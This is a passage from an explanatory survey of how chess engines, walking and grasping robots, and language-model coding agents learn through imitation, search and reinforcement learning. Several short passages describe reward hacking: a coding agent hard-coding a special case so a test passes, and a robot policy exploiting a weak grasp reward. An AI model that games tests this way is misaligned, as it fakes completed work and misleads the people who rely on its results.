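Some developers want a program that plays like a person, for example as a sparring partner. The Maia models predict the move that a human player of a given rating would make. Badanin reports that the latest, Maia-3, predicts 57.1% of moves correctly. A model built for this purpose should predict a blunder when most players at the given rating would make it, so a low Elo rating isn't a defect.

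Copying a very strong player doesn't produce a very strong program either. Badanin trained 14 models to imitate individual top players, starting from a general model rated 1890. The model of Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players of fast chess, came closest to matching its player's moves, but it was also the only one that clearly lost strength, falling to 1850. Game records contain Nakamura's moves but not the calculation behind them, which may be why copying the moves more closely didn't help.

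### Copying a search

A network that copies a search also plays without the calculation that produced the moves. Leela's network can play without search by always choosing the move to which it assigns the highest probability. Miłosz and colleagues use a published rating of 2374 for it in this mode. They argue that training on the results of a search prepares a network poorly for playing without one, partly because the best move can depend on what the player is able to do next.

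Suppose a sacrifice wins if the player finds five exact moves afterwards. A search finds these moves almost every time and recommends the sacrifice. A network with an 80% chance of finding each move completes the sequence only 33% of the time, so it would do better with a quiet move that wins half the time.

Playing without search also causes a distribution shift. Leela's network trains on games played with search, so its weaker play without search leads to positions that are rare in the training data. The same thing happened to the delivery cart when it slipped off the demonstrated route.

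Miłosz and colleagues tried to correct both problems with reinforcement learning. They had Leela's network play 1,024 games at a time against itself without search, and adjusted it 2,000 times. The advantage of a move from position s to position s′ was

A = (1 − v(s′)) − v(s)

where v is the expected score of the player whose turn it is. If the network expects 0.55 before a move, and the opponent can expect only 0.40 after it, the move has an advantage of 0.60 − 0.55 = +0.05.

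Self-play of this kind tends to settle on a few moves too early and stop trying the others. In one run without any protection against this, a single sequence of four opening moves (two by each side) ended up with 99.9% of the probability. The usual protection is a bonus for varied play, but it also encourages moves that no good player would consider. Miłosz and colleagues instead added a penalty for abandoning moves that the original network thought promising:

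Σ p₀(a) · log(p₀(a) / p(a))

Here p₀ is the original network's probability for a move and p is the current one. If a move's probability falls from 30% to 0.1%, its term in the sum is 1.71. A move that had almost no probability under the original network adds almost nothing to the sum, so the current network can give it a probability near zero.

| Further training of Leela's network | Puzzles solved | Change in Elo |
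|---|---|---|
| None | 93.9% | 0 |
| Self-play without protection | 94.1% | +10 |
| Self-play with a bonus for varied play | 94.9% | −6 |
| Self-play with the penalty | 94.9% | +12 |
| Self-play with the penalty, simpler way of sampling moves | 94.7% | +17 |
| Puzzle solutions only | 96.8% | −258 |

The Elo changes have margins of eight or nine points, and each kind of run was done only once, so self-play improved the network's strength slightly at best. Miłosz and colleagues also point out that the best of many runs probably owes part of its lead to luck. Tactical skill, tested on 100,000 puzzles, improved more clearly. With the penalty, the network found 81% of four-move checkmates, up from 77%.

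The version trained only on puzzle solutions solved by far the most puzzles, but against the original network it won 169 of 1,000 games and lost 730. None of the test puzzles were in its training data, so it had become better at solving unfamiliar ones. But unlike most positions in a game, every puzzle has a winning move. Miłosz and colleagues attribute the weaker play to training on a fixed set of positions instead of positions from the network's own games. Another version, trained with a very large bonus for varied play, lost 933 of 1,000 games but still solved 83% of the puzzles in a smaller test.

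The study also bears on the dispute about whether reinforcement learning teaches new skills. In 71% of the positions that the original network got wrong, the right move was already its second choice. Self-play with the penalty corrected about 41% of the errors where the right move had started with a probability above 30%, and none of the 390 where it had started below 5%. The training mostly led the network to pick moves that it had nearly chosen before. But the training was short and the penalty discouraged large changes, so longer training with more exploration might do better.

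### Predicting game records

Badanin's model, CHSM8, learned by predicting the next move in 1.07 billion games from the website Lichess. It has 210 million weights and uses no search. Badanin kept only games in which both players were rated at least 1800, which makes the model a borderline case between prediction and imitation. It always plays the legal move to which it assigns the highest probability, which filters out some of the players' random errors, as in *Transcendence*.

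CHSM8 played 999 games against a version of Stockfish limited to a rating of 2000. It won 139, drew 283 and lost 577, a score of 28%. By the Elo formula, its rating is 1837, 163 points below Stockfish's. It had reached about 1700 after the first 5% of its training, so the remaining 95% added relatively little. A full pass through the data takes about 40 hours on four GPUs. Further training on 26 million games by players rated at least 2200, and a small change to the network, produced the general model with a rating of 1890.

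In matches of 200 games, CHSM8 scored 64% against Maia-2 and 87% against ChessGPT-Base, a language model with 13 times as many weights that had trained on chess games, books and forum posts. General knowledge of language didn't help much in Badanin's preliminary tests either. After 55 minutes of training, a pretrained language model with 494 million weights predicted moves less well than a chess network with 26 million. The smaller network trained on about 15 times as many positions in that time, so the result reflects training speed as well as ability.

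### General language models

Large general models play better than CHSM8's rating might suggest, although the pools differ. Bhaskar and colleagues had several models play 32 games each against eight chess programs of different strengths and estimated their ratings on the Lichess scale:

| Model | Estimated rating |
|---|---|
| QUEEN | 2697 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2071 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1822 |
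| C1-4B | lost every game |

On Badanin's figures, a rating from 32 games would have a margin of error of about 120 points either way. Gemini's lead over Sol may therefore be due to chance, but QUEEN's lead over both is far too large to be. The general models' strength can't come from text prediction alone, because they also had other training and wrote out their reasoning before each move. A game with Sol often cost more than $15.

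QUEEN, Bhaskar and colleagues' own model, has about 4 billion weights. It joins a small general language model to one of Leela's networks, which stays unchanged during training. The language model first learned to read Leela's internal representation by answering questions such as which pieces attack a given square. It then learned to imitate about 8,400 explanations of chess positions that Sol had written. After this stage, QUEEN's rating was 1782.

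Then came seven rounds of search distillation, a version of AlphaZero's loop in words:

1. The model explains a position and names three promising moves.
2. It explains the position that follows each of those moves.
3. Another language model combines the three explanations into a new explanation of the original position.
4. Stockfish compares the new line of play with the model's original one, and the program discards the new explanation if its line is worse.
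5. The model trains on the explanations that remain.

The rating rose to 2697 over the seven rounds, with one drop from 2539 to 2434 that may be noise. Each round used at least 150,000 explanations.

Much of this competence came from other programs. Without Leela's network, an early version of the model lost all its games and chose an acceptable first move in 10% of tactical puzzles rather than 74%. Leela's network on its own is still stronger than QUEEN. Stockfish filtered the training data and supplied a good move whenever all three of the model's suggestions were mistakes.

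Bhaskar and colleagues argue that QUEEN doesn't simply repeat Leela's choice, because the two disagreed in 54% of 1,000 test positions. But each of those positions had at least five moves of nearly equal value, so QUEEN could easily differ from Leela without playing a much worse move. A comparison in positions with a single good move would be more informative.

Sol's explanations could be replaced with templates based on Stockfish's old handwritten evaluation. A version that got its first explanations from these templates started at 2115 and reached 2497 after three rounds, compared with 2346 at the same point for the version that had learned from Sol. Stockfish's developers had removed the evaluation because it no longer improved play, but its named concepts were still useful for explaining moves.

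### Puzzles, engine games and a checker

C1-4B, which lost all 32 games, was trained on chess puzzles, and its developers report that it finds the right first move in 48% of them. *Generalization or Memorization?* (Tang, 2026) examines how much such results reveal about a model's ability to play chess. Tang trained a language model with only 25 million weights on pairs of positions and best moves, with no explanations or other text. He tested it on 600 positions from puzzles with a forced checkmate in one to three moves.

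| Training data | Number of positions | Right moves | Legal moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | 13,341,057 | 81.7% | 98.5% |
| Games between versions of Stockfish | 54,681 | 2.2% | 28.3% |
| Both | 13,395,738 | 84.6% | 99.5% |

None of the test positions had appeared in the puzzle training data, so the first model hadn't memorised the answers. But it had trained on millions of positions of the same kind, and the experiment doesn't show how well it would play a whole game.

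The puzzle model had 244 times as many positions as the game model, so the difference in their tactics could come from the kind of data, the amount, or both. The game model struggled with legal moves even though games contain plenty of them to learn from, which suggests that the amount mattered a lot. It also trained on 25 billion characters of text. If a position and its move take about 70 characters, it trained on each pair over 6,000 times, which favours memorising. Separating these explanations would require training one model on 54,681 puzzle positions and another on 13 million positions from games. Tang warns that the result doesn't refute claims about models that learned from far more games.

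Tang also added a checker to RedPajama, a general language model with 3 billion weights. The checker rejected illegal moves and used Stockfish to reject legal moves that didn't bring checkmate closer. After each rejection, it gave the model a description of the error and a list of the legal moves. The model had up to ten tries. RedPajama found the right move in 1.2% of positions with one try and in 2.0% with ten tries but no feedback. With feedback, it found the right move in 21.2% of positions and produced at least one legal move in 95.3%, up from 19.3% with one try.

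This is a large gain, but it is a poor measure of the model's skill at chess. In a position with 35 legal moves and one solution, ten different moves picked at random would include the solution 29% of the time. The checker also depended on Stockfish, which can solve these puzzles alone in a twentieth of a second. A check for legal moves is more useful in practice, because a short program can do it without being able to choose a good move.

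Feedback was less helpful for ChessGPT-Base, which could already play some chess. It found the right move in 58.7% of positions with ten separate tries and in 33.8% with the checker's feedback. Small changes to the prompt also had large effects. When Tang added the number of moves to checkmate to the prompt, RedPajama's share of legal moves fell from 19.3% to 3.1%, while that of a similar model rose from 5.5% to 20.0%.

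### The systems compared

The ratings below are comparable only within the same pool. "Without search" means that the program chooses its move directly from the network's outputs.

| System | Route | Strength | Rating pool | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish with handwritten evaluation | Hand design, with search during play | About 250 below the neural version | Versions of Stockfish | Years of expert work and testing |
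| Stockfish 19 | Handwritten search, evaluation copied from Leela | Up to 44 above Stockfish 18 | Versions of Stockfish | Scoring hundreds of billions of positions |
| AlphaZero | Search during training and play | Above the best handwritten programs of its time | Matches between programs | Millions of games with a tree search at every move |
| Ruoss and colleagues' network | Imitation of Stockfish | 2895 | People in fast games on Lichess | Stockfish's analysis of the training positions |
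| The same network | Imitation of Stockfish | 2299 | Tournament of chess programs | As above |
| Leela's network without search | Imitation of a search | 2374 | Earlier published rating | The searches that it copies |
| The same network after self-play | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 12 to 17 above the original | Versions of the network | 2,000 more training steps |
| The same network after puzzle training | Imitation of puzzle solutions | 258 below the original | Versions of the network | Loss of strength in whole games |
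| CHSM8 | Prediction of game records | 1837 | Stockfish limited to 2000 | 1.07 billion games and about 40 hours on four GPUs |
| Maia-2 | Imitation of people | About 100 below CHSM8 | Direct match of 200 games | Human games at many levels |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Prediction and later training | 2071 | Eight programs, Lichess scale | Often over $15 per game |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Prediction and later training | 2201 | Eight programs, Lichess scale | Long reasoning at every move |
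| QUEEN | Prediction, then search distillation | 2697 | Eight programs, Lichess scale | Seven training rounds, plus Leela's network and Stockfish's checks |

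## Walking and grasping in robots

A robot that falls over may damage a leg, whereas a chess program can lose a million games without damaging anything. Attempts on a real robot also can't run faster than real time. Robot developers therefore look for alternatives to trial and error on the machine itself, and they have found different ones for walking and for grasping.

A walking robot touches the ground at only a few points. Its engineers designed the feet and know the robot's masses, joints and motors, so a simulator needs only a rough description of the ground to predict the robot's movements fairly well. Scoring is also simple, since the goal is to move at the commanded speed without falling. Demonstrating walking is much harder, because nobody can control the 12 motors in a four-legged robot's legs by hand many times a second.

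Grasping is harder to simulate than walking but easier to demonstrate. To simulate a kitchen, engineers would need the shape, weight, stiffness and slipperiness of every bag, sponge and shirt in it, and small errors in these properties can determine whether an object stays in the gripper. But a person steering a robot arm by remote control can usually pick the object up. Developers have therefore mostly turned to reinforcement learning in simulation for walking robots and to imitation for robot arms.

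### Planning steps and forces

The main alternative to learning how to walk is model predictive control (MPC), which repeats four steps many times a second:

1. Measure: estimate the body's position, speed and tilt.
2. Place the feet: decide which feet will be on the ground and where the next ones should land.
3. Plan the forces: find the forces at the feet that will keep the body closest to the desired motion over the next fraction of a second.
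4. Act: turn the first of these forces into motor commands, then start again with new measurements.

A well-known handwritten rule for the second step goes back to Marc Raibert's hopping robots of the 1980s:

p = v · T / 2 + k · (v − v*)

Here p is how far in front of the hip the foot should land, v is the robot's speed, v* is the desired speed, T is how long the foot stays on the ground, and k is a constant. If the robot is moving at a desired speed of 1 metre per second and T is 0.3 seconds, the foot lands 15 centimetres ahead. If a push speeds the robot up to 1.5 metres per second and k is 0.1 seconds, the foot lands 27.5 centimetres ahead, which slows the body down.

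The third step often treats the robot as a single solid block, so that its mass times its acceleration equals its weight plus the forces at the feet. Feet can push on the ground but not pull, and they slip if the sideways force exceeds the downward force times the coefficient of friction. A 30-kilogram robot weighs about 294 newtons. With a friction coefficient of 0.5, its feet can push sideways with up to 147 newtons, enough to accelerate it at 4.9 metres per second squared. On ice, with a coefficient of 0.05, the limit is a tenth of that. A controller still set to 0.5 may plan a push that makes the robot slip.

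Model predictive control (MPC) combines hand design with search at the time of use. *RL-Augmented MPC for Non-Gaited Legged and Hybrid Locomotion* (2026) attributes MPC's success to constant replanning, explicit limits and behavior that engineers can interpret. However, MPC depends on an accurate model and needs careful tuning, according to *PACE* (2026).

*ZEST* (Sleiman, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how Boston Dynamics used model predictive control for the dance and parkour routines of its humanoid robot Atlas. Engineers derived the motions from animations, and the controller kept the robot close to those motions. Such controllers usually work only if the parts of the body that will touch the ground are specified in advance, so most can't make a robot crawl on its elbows and belly.

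### Learning to walk in simulation

Miller, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot*, trained a policy for Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot. The policy is a neural network that runs fifty times a second. Its inputs are the commanded speed and the robot's speed, tilt, joint angles and previous action. It outputs a target position for each of the 12 joints, and a feedback controller turns the targets into motor torques. The reward has 16 terms. A few are for following the command, and the rest concern things like slipping feet, hard landings and jerky movements, so this method needs a good deal of hand design too.

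A policy trained in a single simulated world can depend on details that are wrong in the real one. To prevent this, Miller and colleagues changed the physics from one attempt to the next. Static friction varied between 0.3 and 1.0, and the body could be up to 2.5 kilograms lighter or heavier than normal. The ground was uneven, and random pushes changed the robot's speed by up to half a metre per second. The policy doesn't receive the friction or the mass as an input, so it has to move in a way that works across the whole range.

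But a policy trained to handle a wide range of conditions may be slower and less precise than one trained for the actual robot. Miller and colleagues therefore recorded Spot's movements under a first policy, then searched for the joint friction and motor limits that made the simulated robot's movements statistically most similar to the recordings. Retraining with these settings raised Spot's top sustained speed on a running track from 3.7 to 5.2 metres per second. Under the retrained policy, Spot also recovered from slips on soapy plastic plates and stayed upright.

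Miller and colleagues point out that 5.2 metres per second is more than three times the top speed of Spot's standard controller, which Boston Dynamics lists as 1.6 metres per second in its product specifications. However, a manufacturer may limit a product's speed for safety. The increase from 3.7 to 5.2 metres per second is better evidence for the method, because both speeds come from tests on the same robot.

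Imitation can make a robot's movements look more natural. Sleiman and colleagues rewarded simulated robots for following movements recorded from people, extracted from video or drawn by animators. At first the simulator applied a helping force to the robot's body, then reduced it as the policy improved. Training one skill took about ten hours on one GPU. The Atlas robot then walked with a heel-to-toe step, which is very hard to get from a handwritten reward, and could also crawl on its elbows and perform a short breakdance. Boston Dynamics, which co-wrote the study, reports consistent success on its own robots, using a separate policy for each skill. In simulation, the learned policies were about as good as the company's model predictive controller at walking and better at jogging and cartwheels.

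### Comparing walking controllers

*MOBIUS* (2025) compares MPC with a learned policy on a single two-legged robot. While the robot stood still, the researchers applied disturbances lasting a tenth of a second and increased them until it failed. It failed at about 0.05 metres per second with MPC, but remained stable up to 0.25 with the learned policy. The learned policy also had smaller errors in sideways motion and turning, though it was slightly worse at holding a forward speed. The robot's asymmetric body is hard to model, which favours learning in this comparison. The result also depends on how well the researchers tuned each controller.

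*Mechanical Intelligence-Aware Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Humanoids with Parallel Actuation* (2025) reports a similar comparison on a real humanoid called BRUCE. Using MPC, BRUCE could keep stepping on synthetic grass for 15 minutes but was unreliable on foam and concrete, despite attempts to tune the controller. The learned policy walked slowly on smooth concrete, at up to 0.18 metres per second. It ran 50 times a second, compared with 500 for MPC.

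Akki and Chen (2025), in *Benchmarking Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning Based Control for Legged Robot*, compared a learned policy with model predictive control (MPC) on a simulated four-legged robot. The learned policy handled disturbances better and used less energy, but it struggled on new terrain, and MPC recovered better from large pushes. One likely reason is that MPC calculates a response to whatever it measures, while a learned policy may have no useful response to situations far outside its training.

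Several groups combine learned policies with model predictive control (MPC). In *RL-Augmented MPC for Non-Gaited Legged and Hybrid Locomotion*, a learned policy makes the high-level decisions and MPC carries them out. This let the robot find irregular stepping patterns instead of repeating a fixed one. *Learning a Vision-Based Footstep Planner for Hierarchical Walking Control* (2025) also uses a learned policy to choose the footsteps. In simulation, the robot had fewer hard collisions than with MPC and succeeded more often on stairs and slopes, but it could get stuck between obstacles, stepping in place.

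*Accelerating and Scaling MPC-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Locomotion and Manipulation* (2026) uses MPC to guide training through the reward. The resulting policy withstood pushes from every direction tested better than one trained without MPC guidance. Planning one full cycle of steps ahead gave the best overall results, and planning further ahead didn't help.

### Recording an operator

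To collect demonstrations of grasping, an operator steers the robot with a second pair of arms or with virtual-reality controllers, while a computer records the camera images, joint positions and commands. Each hour of data takes an operator at least an hour to record. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, says it trained its 2024 model π0 on over 10,000 hours of robot data, which is at least five years of full-time work for one operator.

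π0 and its successors are vision-language-action models. They take camera images, joint positions and an instruction such as "fold the shirt", and output motor commands. Developers start with a model pretrained on images and text, which can already tell a shirt from a towel, and then train it on the demonstrations. To limit the build-up of small errors, the model outputs a chunk of actions at a time (for π0, up to 50 actions, or about one second of movement), although the robot then reacts more slowly to surprises.

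Most demonstrations show an operator doing the job well, so the policy gets few examples of recovering when something goes wrong. In *Exploratory Midtraining for Robot Policies*, Kshitiz, Hu and colleagues (2026) had a second person disturb the work to create such examples and to cover more ways of getting from one situation to another. While the operator packed groceries, for instance, this person might take an item back out of the box, and the operator had to carry on from there. In simulated packing, a box of crackers could be on the table or in one of three trays. Ordinary demonstrations contained 3 of the 12 possible moves between these places, and the disturbed ones contained 7.

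Kshitiz and colleagues trained π0.5, Physical Intelligence's 2025 model, on each kind of data and tested it on real robots with unfamiliar versions of five tasks:

| Task | Ordinary demonstrations | Disturbed demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Taking LEGO apart ("interlock") | 5 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Taking LEGO apart ("double") | 2 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Packing groceries | 4 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Folding trousers | 3 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
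| Folding a T-shirt | 5 of 20 | 9 of 20 |

The robots succeeded in 19 of 100 attempts, compared with 60 of 100 with the better data. The research came mostly from universities, with funding and co-authors from the Toyota Research Institute, so it is also an outside test of a company's model.

They were also slower than people. In simulated packing, operators finished 86% of their demonstrations within two minutes. After training on 5.2 hours of disturbed demonstrations, the policy completed 55.5% of unfamiliar tasks in two minutes and 69.3% in six. Part of this gain came from retrying after a failed grasp. The policy trained on ordinary demonstrations was less successful at retrying.

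In simulation, 2.6 hours of demonstrations recorded while the operator was being disturbed gave about the same success rate as 5.2 hours of ordinary demonstrations (60.3% and 58.7%). On a real robot, disturbing the operator takes a second person, so the working hours would be about equal. With the smallest amount of data, ordinary demonstrations were better, at 16.5% compared with 6.0%. The stronger argument for disturbing the operator is that the success rate kept rising with more data, to a level that ordinary demonstrations didn't reach in the experiment.

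Dividing the job into subtasks also helped. On long, unfamiliar packing tasks, the policy succeeded in 20.0% of attempts when it was trained and run with one instruction for the whole job, and in 57.6% when it had a separate instruction for each subtask, such as putting the sugar box in the medium tray.

General knowledge isn't enough to carry out these subtasks quickly. When Kshitiz and colleagues had GPT-6.2 Astra control the robot directly, it correctly planned to hold the LEGO structure with one arm and pull off a brick with the other. But it took 88 minutes to take apart and sort one structure.

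### Practice on the real robot

Demonstrations can give a robot enough skill to learn from its own attempts. Kshitiz and colleagues used a simple method for this:

1. Let the policy attempt the task until it succeeds.
2. Add the successful attempt to the training data and discard the failures.
3. Train on a mixture of the successes and the original demonstrations, then repeat.

This amounts to reinforcement learning with an advantage of 1 for success and 0 for failure. On the real packing task, the policy trained on disturbed demonstrations took 28 attempts to collect 20 successes, and training on those successes raised its success rate from 60% to 85%. Each rate was measured over only 20 test attempts, so the uncertainty is large, with a 95% interval of 64% to 95% for the 85% rate. The policy trained on ordinary demonstrations took 82 attempts to collect 20 successes. Its success rate stayed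 at 20% after training on them, although it packed more of the items.

This method also copies any bad moves in a successful attempt. Before practice, the policy trained on ordinary demonstrations packed a bag of crisps instead of a stuffed yak in 11 of 20 attempts. After practice, it knocked over or dropped the hand soap in 12 of 20 attempts, and in six of these it then packed unrequested chewing gum. The other policy packed a wrong item in three of 20 attempts before practice and in none afterwards.

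Physical Intelligence's π*0.6, from November 2025, learns from failures as well. Its training data combines demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and corrections by people who take over when it makes a mistake. A second network estimates how close the robot is to finishing the task. Training labels an action "good" if it improves this estimate more than expected and "bad" otherwise. The policy learns to produce actions that match a given label, and in use it always receives the label "good". Failed attempts are useful because they can contain good actions and give the policy examples of bad ones.

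Physical Intelligence reports that this more than doubled the number of completions per hour on some of its hardest tasks and roughly halved the failure rate. If the policy was already fairly reliable, most of the increase in completions must come from faster work, because halving a failure rate of 20%, for example, raises successes per attempt by only an eighth. The company also says that a robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours. It made these measurements itself, on its own robots and on tasks it selected. In 2026 it reported that a more general successor, π0.7, matched such specially trained models on several tasks, again in its own tests.

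### Tasks people can't demonstrate

A robot can't learn a task by imitation if the operator can't demonstrate it. In *Learning Beyond What Humans Can Demonstrate*, Song, Mittal and Jain (2026) chose three tasks that are very hard to do by remote control. In one, the robot had to lift a plate of eight small tomatoes with two arms without spilling any. In another, it had to pass a marker from one gripper to the other and stand it upright. In the third, it had to pour wine into a glass held by a robot hand.

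Operators who fail at such a task can still say what went wrong, for example that the plate tilted. Song and colleagues had an AI coding agent turn a description of each task into a program that filters the operator's commands. The plate program kept both grippers at nearly the same height. After every ten attempts, the agent studied the recordings and revised the program. The first marker program made the arms respond too slowly. After the agent fixed that, the operator got the marker upright in nine of the next ten attempts but knocked it over when letting go. The next version held the gripper still while its fingers opened, then allowed it to move only slowly upwards.

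| Success rate | Tomatoes | Marker | Wine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator without a filter | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Operator with an expert's filter | 20% | 60% | 60% |
| Operator with the agent's best filter | 70% | 90% | 90% |
| Trained policy with the filter | 70% | 60% | 60% |
| The same policy without the filter | 0% | 40% | 40% |

Each figure comes from ten attempts, so a rate of 70% could easily be 40% or 90% in the long run. Song and colleagues also picked the agent's best filter after seeing the results of three rounds, so it may look better than it is. Even so, the operators succeeded in 25 of 30 attempts, up from one in 30.

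The trained policies depended on the filter during use as well as during recording. Policies trained on unfiltered attempts succeeded at most 20% of the time with the same filter, so the quality of the recordings mattered too. With the filter on, training on imperfect attempts as well as successes gave better results than training on successes alone. The method still needs an operator who can do the task with help, but it extends imitation to tasks where unaided operators produce almost no usable demonstrations.

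### Ten demonstrations and a planner

Zhou, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *ReinforceGen*, combine a motion planner, imitation and reinforcement learning. Most of a robot arm's movement is just travel through empty air, which a planner can handle. Only the short parts where the gripper touches something require learning. The system works as follows:

1. A person demonstrates the task ten times and marks where each stage begins and which object it concerns.
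2. A program replays these movements in simulation with the objects in new positions, shifting each movement along with its object, until it has 1,000 successful demonstrations.
3. Imitation learning on these trains one policy for each contact stage and a predictor of where the arm should be when the stage starts.
4. Reinforcement learning trains a second policy that adds small corrections to the actions of the first.

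The reward for the corrections is 1 for completing the stage, minus a penalty proportional to the square of each correction, so the arm stays close to the demonstrated movement unless a change helps it complete the stage.

On five simulated tasks, imitation and planning alone succeeded in 44.7% of attempts. Updating the target position as the wrist camera approached the object raised this to 66.9%, and the complete system reached 84.6%. More than half of the improvement therefore came from updating the target position, without any reinforcement learning. When a real arm had to place a square nut on a peg, the success rate rose from 25% to 70%, each measured over 20 attempts, though the objects started within a few centimetres of fixed positions. On a second real task, threading a needle through a ring, the system succeeded in only 35% of attempts.

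An early version exploited a weak reward by learning to grasp the nut in ways that counted as success for the first stage but made the second stage much harder. It completed 45% of attempts in simulation and 15% on the real arm, less than before reinforcement learning. Zhou and colleagues fixed this by training a model to predict from each finished grasp whether the whole task would succeed, and rejecting grasps that were unlikely to lead to success. A handwritten test for a stable grasp worked at least as well, with 85% success on the real arm.

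They also tried to replace the planner with a single policy trained on recordings of a version of the system that received the objects' exact positions. The success rate fell only from 89.4% to 83.6% in the simulated threading task, but it fell from 87.2% to 28.0% in a task with long movements between stages, apparently because those movements were harder to imitate than to plan.

### Planning with a learned video model

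V-JEPA 2, which Meta presented in June 2025, gets most of its competence from prediction. Its developers trained it on over a million hours of internet video by hiding parts of each clip and having the model predict an internal numerical summary of them. Because it predicts this summary instead of every pixel, it doesn't have to predict details like the exact pattern of leaves on a tree.

These videos don't include a robot's commands, so Meta then trained a second network on less than 62 hours of recordings from robot arms. From the summary of the current camera image and a proposed movement, this network predicts the summary of the next image. To act, the system receives a picture of the goal and looks for the movement a that minimises

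| predicted summary after a − summary of the goal |

The robot tries out many movements in a learned model, carries out the best one, then uses the new camera image to plan again. Model predictive control for walking follows the same cycle, but uses handwritten physics instead of a learned model.

Meta reports that the system picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in 65 to 80% of attempts in two laboratories that had contributed no training data. It had no reward for the task and no demonstrations marked as right or wrong. But people had to supply pictures of the intermediate steps, such as the object in the gripper, and the system took about 16 seconds to plan each movement. In 2026, Meta also measured a 20 percentage point improvement in grasping success with a successor, V-JEPA 2.1.

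Other developers reduce the planning time by training one model to predict both the upcoming video and the actions that lead to it. NVIDIA's DreamZero (2026) works this way and can update its actions about seven times a second. It does not compare many possible movements before choosing one, so it depends more on good recorded actions to copy.

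## How language-model agents combine the routes

A coding agent is a language model that can read files, edit them and run commands. One of its recurring subtasks is to find and fix the cause of a failing test. The inputs are the program and the test's error message, and the output is an edit. The edit succeeds if the test now passes and the tests that passed before still do.

Suppose delivery carts hold ten parcels each. A program works out how many carts to send by dividing the number of parcels by ten and dropping the remainder. For 25 parcels it returns 2, so it fails a test where the correct answer is 3. The correct fix is to round up. Adding 1 to every result also makes this test pass, but then 20 parcels get three carts instead of two.

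### From predicting text to repairing programs

Pretraining gives the model its knowledge of programming. The training text includes a lot of code, as well as error messages and discussions of bugs, so the model can connect "expected 3, got 2" with a dropped remainder. But a base model, which has had no training beyond this stage, only continues text. After an error message, it may write more error messages or a forum post from someone with the same problem, because both often follow error messages in the training text.

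Fine-tuning on worked examples teaches the model to act on what it knows. Each example shows a complete repair: running the test, reading the message, opening the file, changing a line and running the tests again. The examples also show how to write each command so that other software can carry it out. In *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) report that fine-tuning on examples of following instructions raised one base model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects, from 30.6% to 77.8%, and another's from 4.2% to 59.4%. Guessing among four options would get 25%, so the second model probably gave few usable answers at first. The examples are unlikely to have taught it enough law, medicine and other subjects to explain the gain.

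Models that score higher after fine-tuning can end up worse than lower-scoring ones after identical reinforcement learning, according to work by Kang and colleagues cited in *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026).

In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts many repairs and a verifier runs the tests. This is the first stage that measures whether an edit worked, and the measurement is only as good as the tests. An agent that adds a special case for 25 parcels gets the full reward unless another test fails.

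The harness involves no training. It is the ordinary software around the model, and for this subtask it repeats four steps:

1. Send the model the task and a record of what has happened so far.
2. Find the command in the model's reply.
3. Run the command and add its output to the record.
4. Stop if the model reports that it has finished or if the agent has used up its turns, time or money.

Engineers write the harness by hand and can build their own knowledge into it. For example, they can make it block any edit to the test files, or run every test before it accepts a repair. The harness also has to shorten the record when the record gets too long for the model to read. If it keeps only the last 200 lines of a long test log and the useful message is on line 12, the model has to work without that message.

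### Recovering from mistakes

In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) examined which steps reinforcement learning improves. They put a small language model, Qwen3-4B, at the same points in a task before and after training, and had each version propose 16 next actions. In a programming task, they scored each action by the share of tests that the code passed. The trained version's actions were better on average at only 46.8% of these points. In FrozenLake, a game about crossing a grid without falling into a hole, they were better at 42.8%.

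When the researchers inserted a wrong action just before the comparison, the result changed, and the trained version did better at 67.3% of points in the programming task and 65.7% in the game. When both versions continued from the same errors in the programming task, the trained one succeeded 38.5% of the time and the original 22.9%.

With the parcel program, such an agent might be just as likely as before to start by adding 1 to every result, but it would respond better when the test for 20 parcels then failed. Responding to the failure takes extra turns, and when Zhu and colleagues allowed fewer turns, the advantage of the trained models shrank and on some tasks reversed. During training on the programming task, the average reward for whole attempts rose by 0.331 while the average score of single steps fell by 0.097.

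An agent that makes more mistakes and then repairs them is acceptable for editing a copy of a program, but not for deleting customer records. Zhu and colleagues partly corrected this problem by varying the turn limit during training, which improved results across the limits they tested and reduced the decline in single-step performance.

### Many attempts before and after training

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning creates new skills or only makes existing ones more dependable. Much of the dispute concerns pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Some argue that if the original model can also solve a problem within a few hundred attempts, training hasn't taught it anything fundamentally new.

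In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems that include pictures. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models caught up and then overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, an original model with 32 billion weights was about nine percentage points ahead at 128 attempts.

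Lucky guesses explain little of this. In programming, a guess rarely passes all the tests. In mathematics, Yue and colleagues read each model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved in a set of school exercises. The original model had at least one valid solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of its 25.

A simple example shows how training can improve the first attempt and still lose problems. Suppose a model solves half of all problems 30% of the time and the other half 1% of the time. Training raises the first rate to 60% and lowers the second to 0.1%:

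| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Solved in one attempt | 15.5% | 30% |
| Solved at least once in 256 attempts | 96% | 61% |

Yue and colleagues observed the same pattern during training. On the training problems, the success rate for a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell. The original model also assigned fairly high probabilities to the trained model's answers. By contrast, a model trained by distillation, which copied a stronger teacher's solutions, did better than its base model at every number of attempts.

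*What Broke & Why* reports a small test with a similar outcome. Reinforcement learning raised the success rate of a model with 14 billion weights by 2.1 percentage points with one attempt per problem, but lowered it from 66.7% to 63.3% with 64 attempts. This is weak evidence, since on a set of 30 problems that drop would be a single problem.

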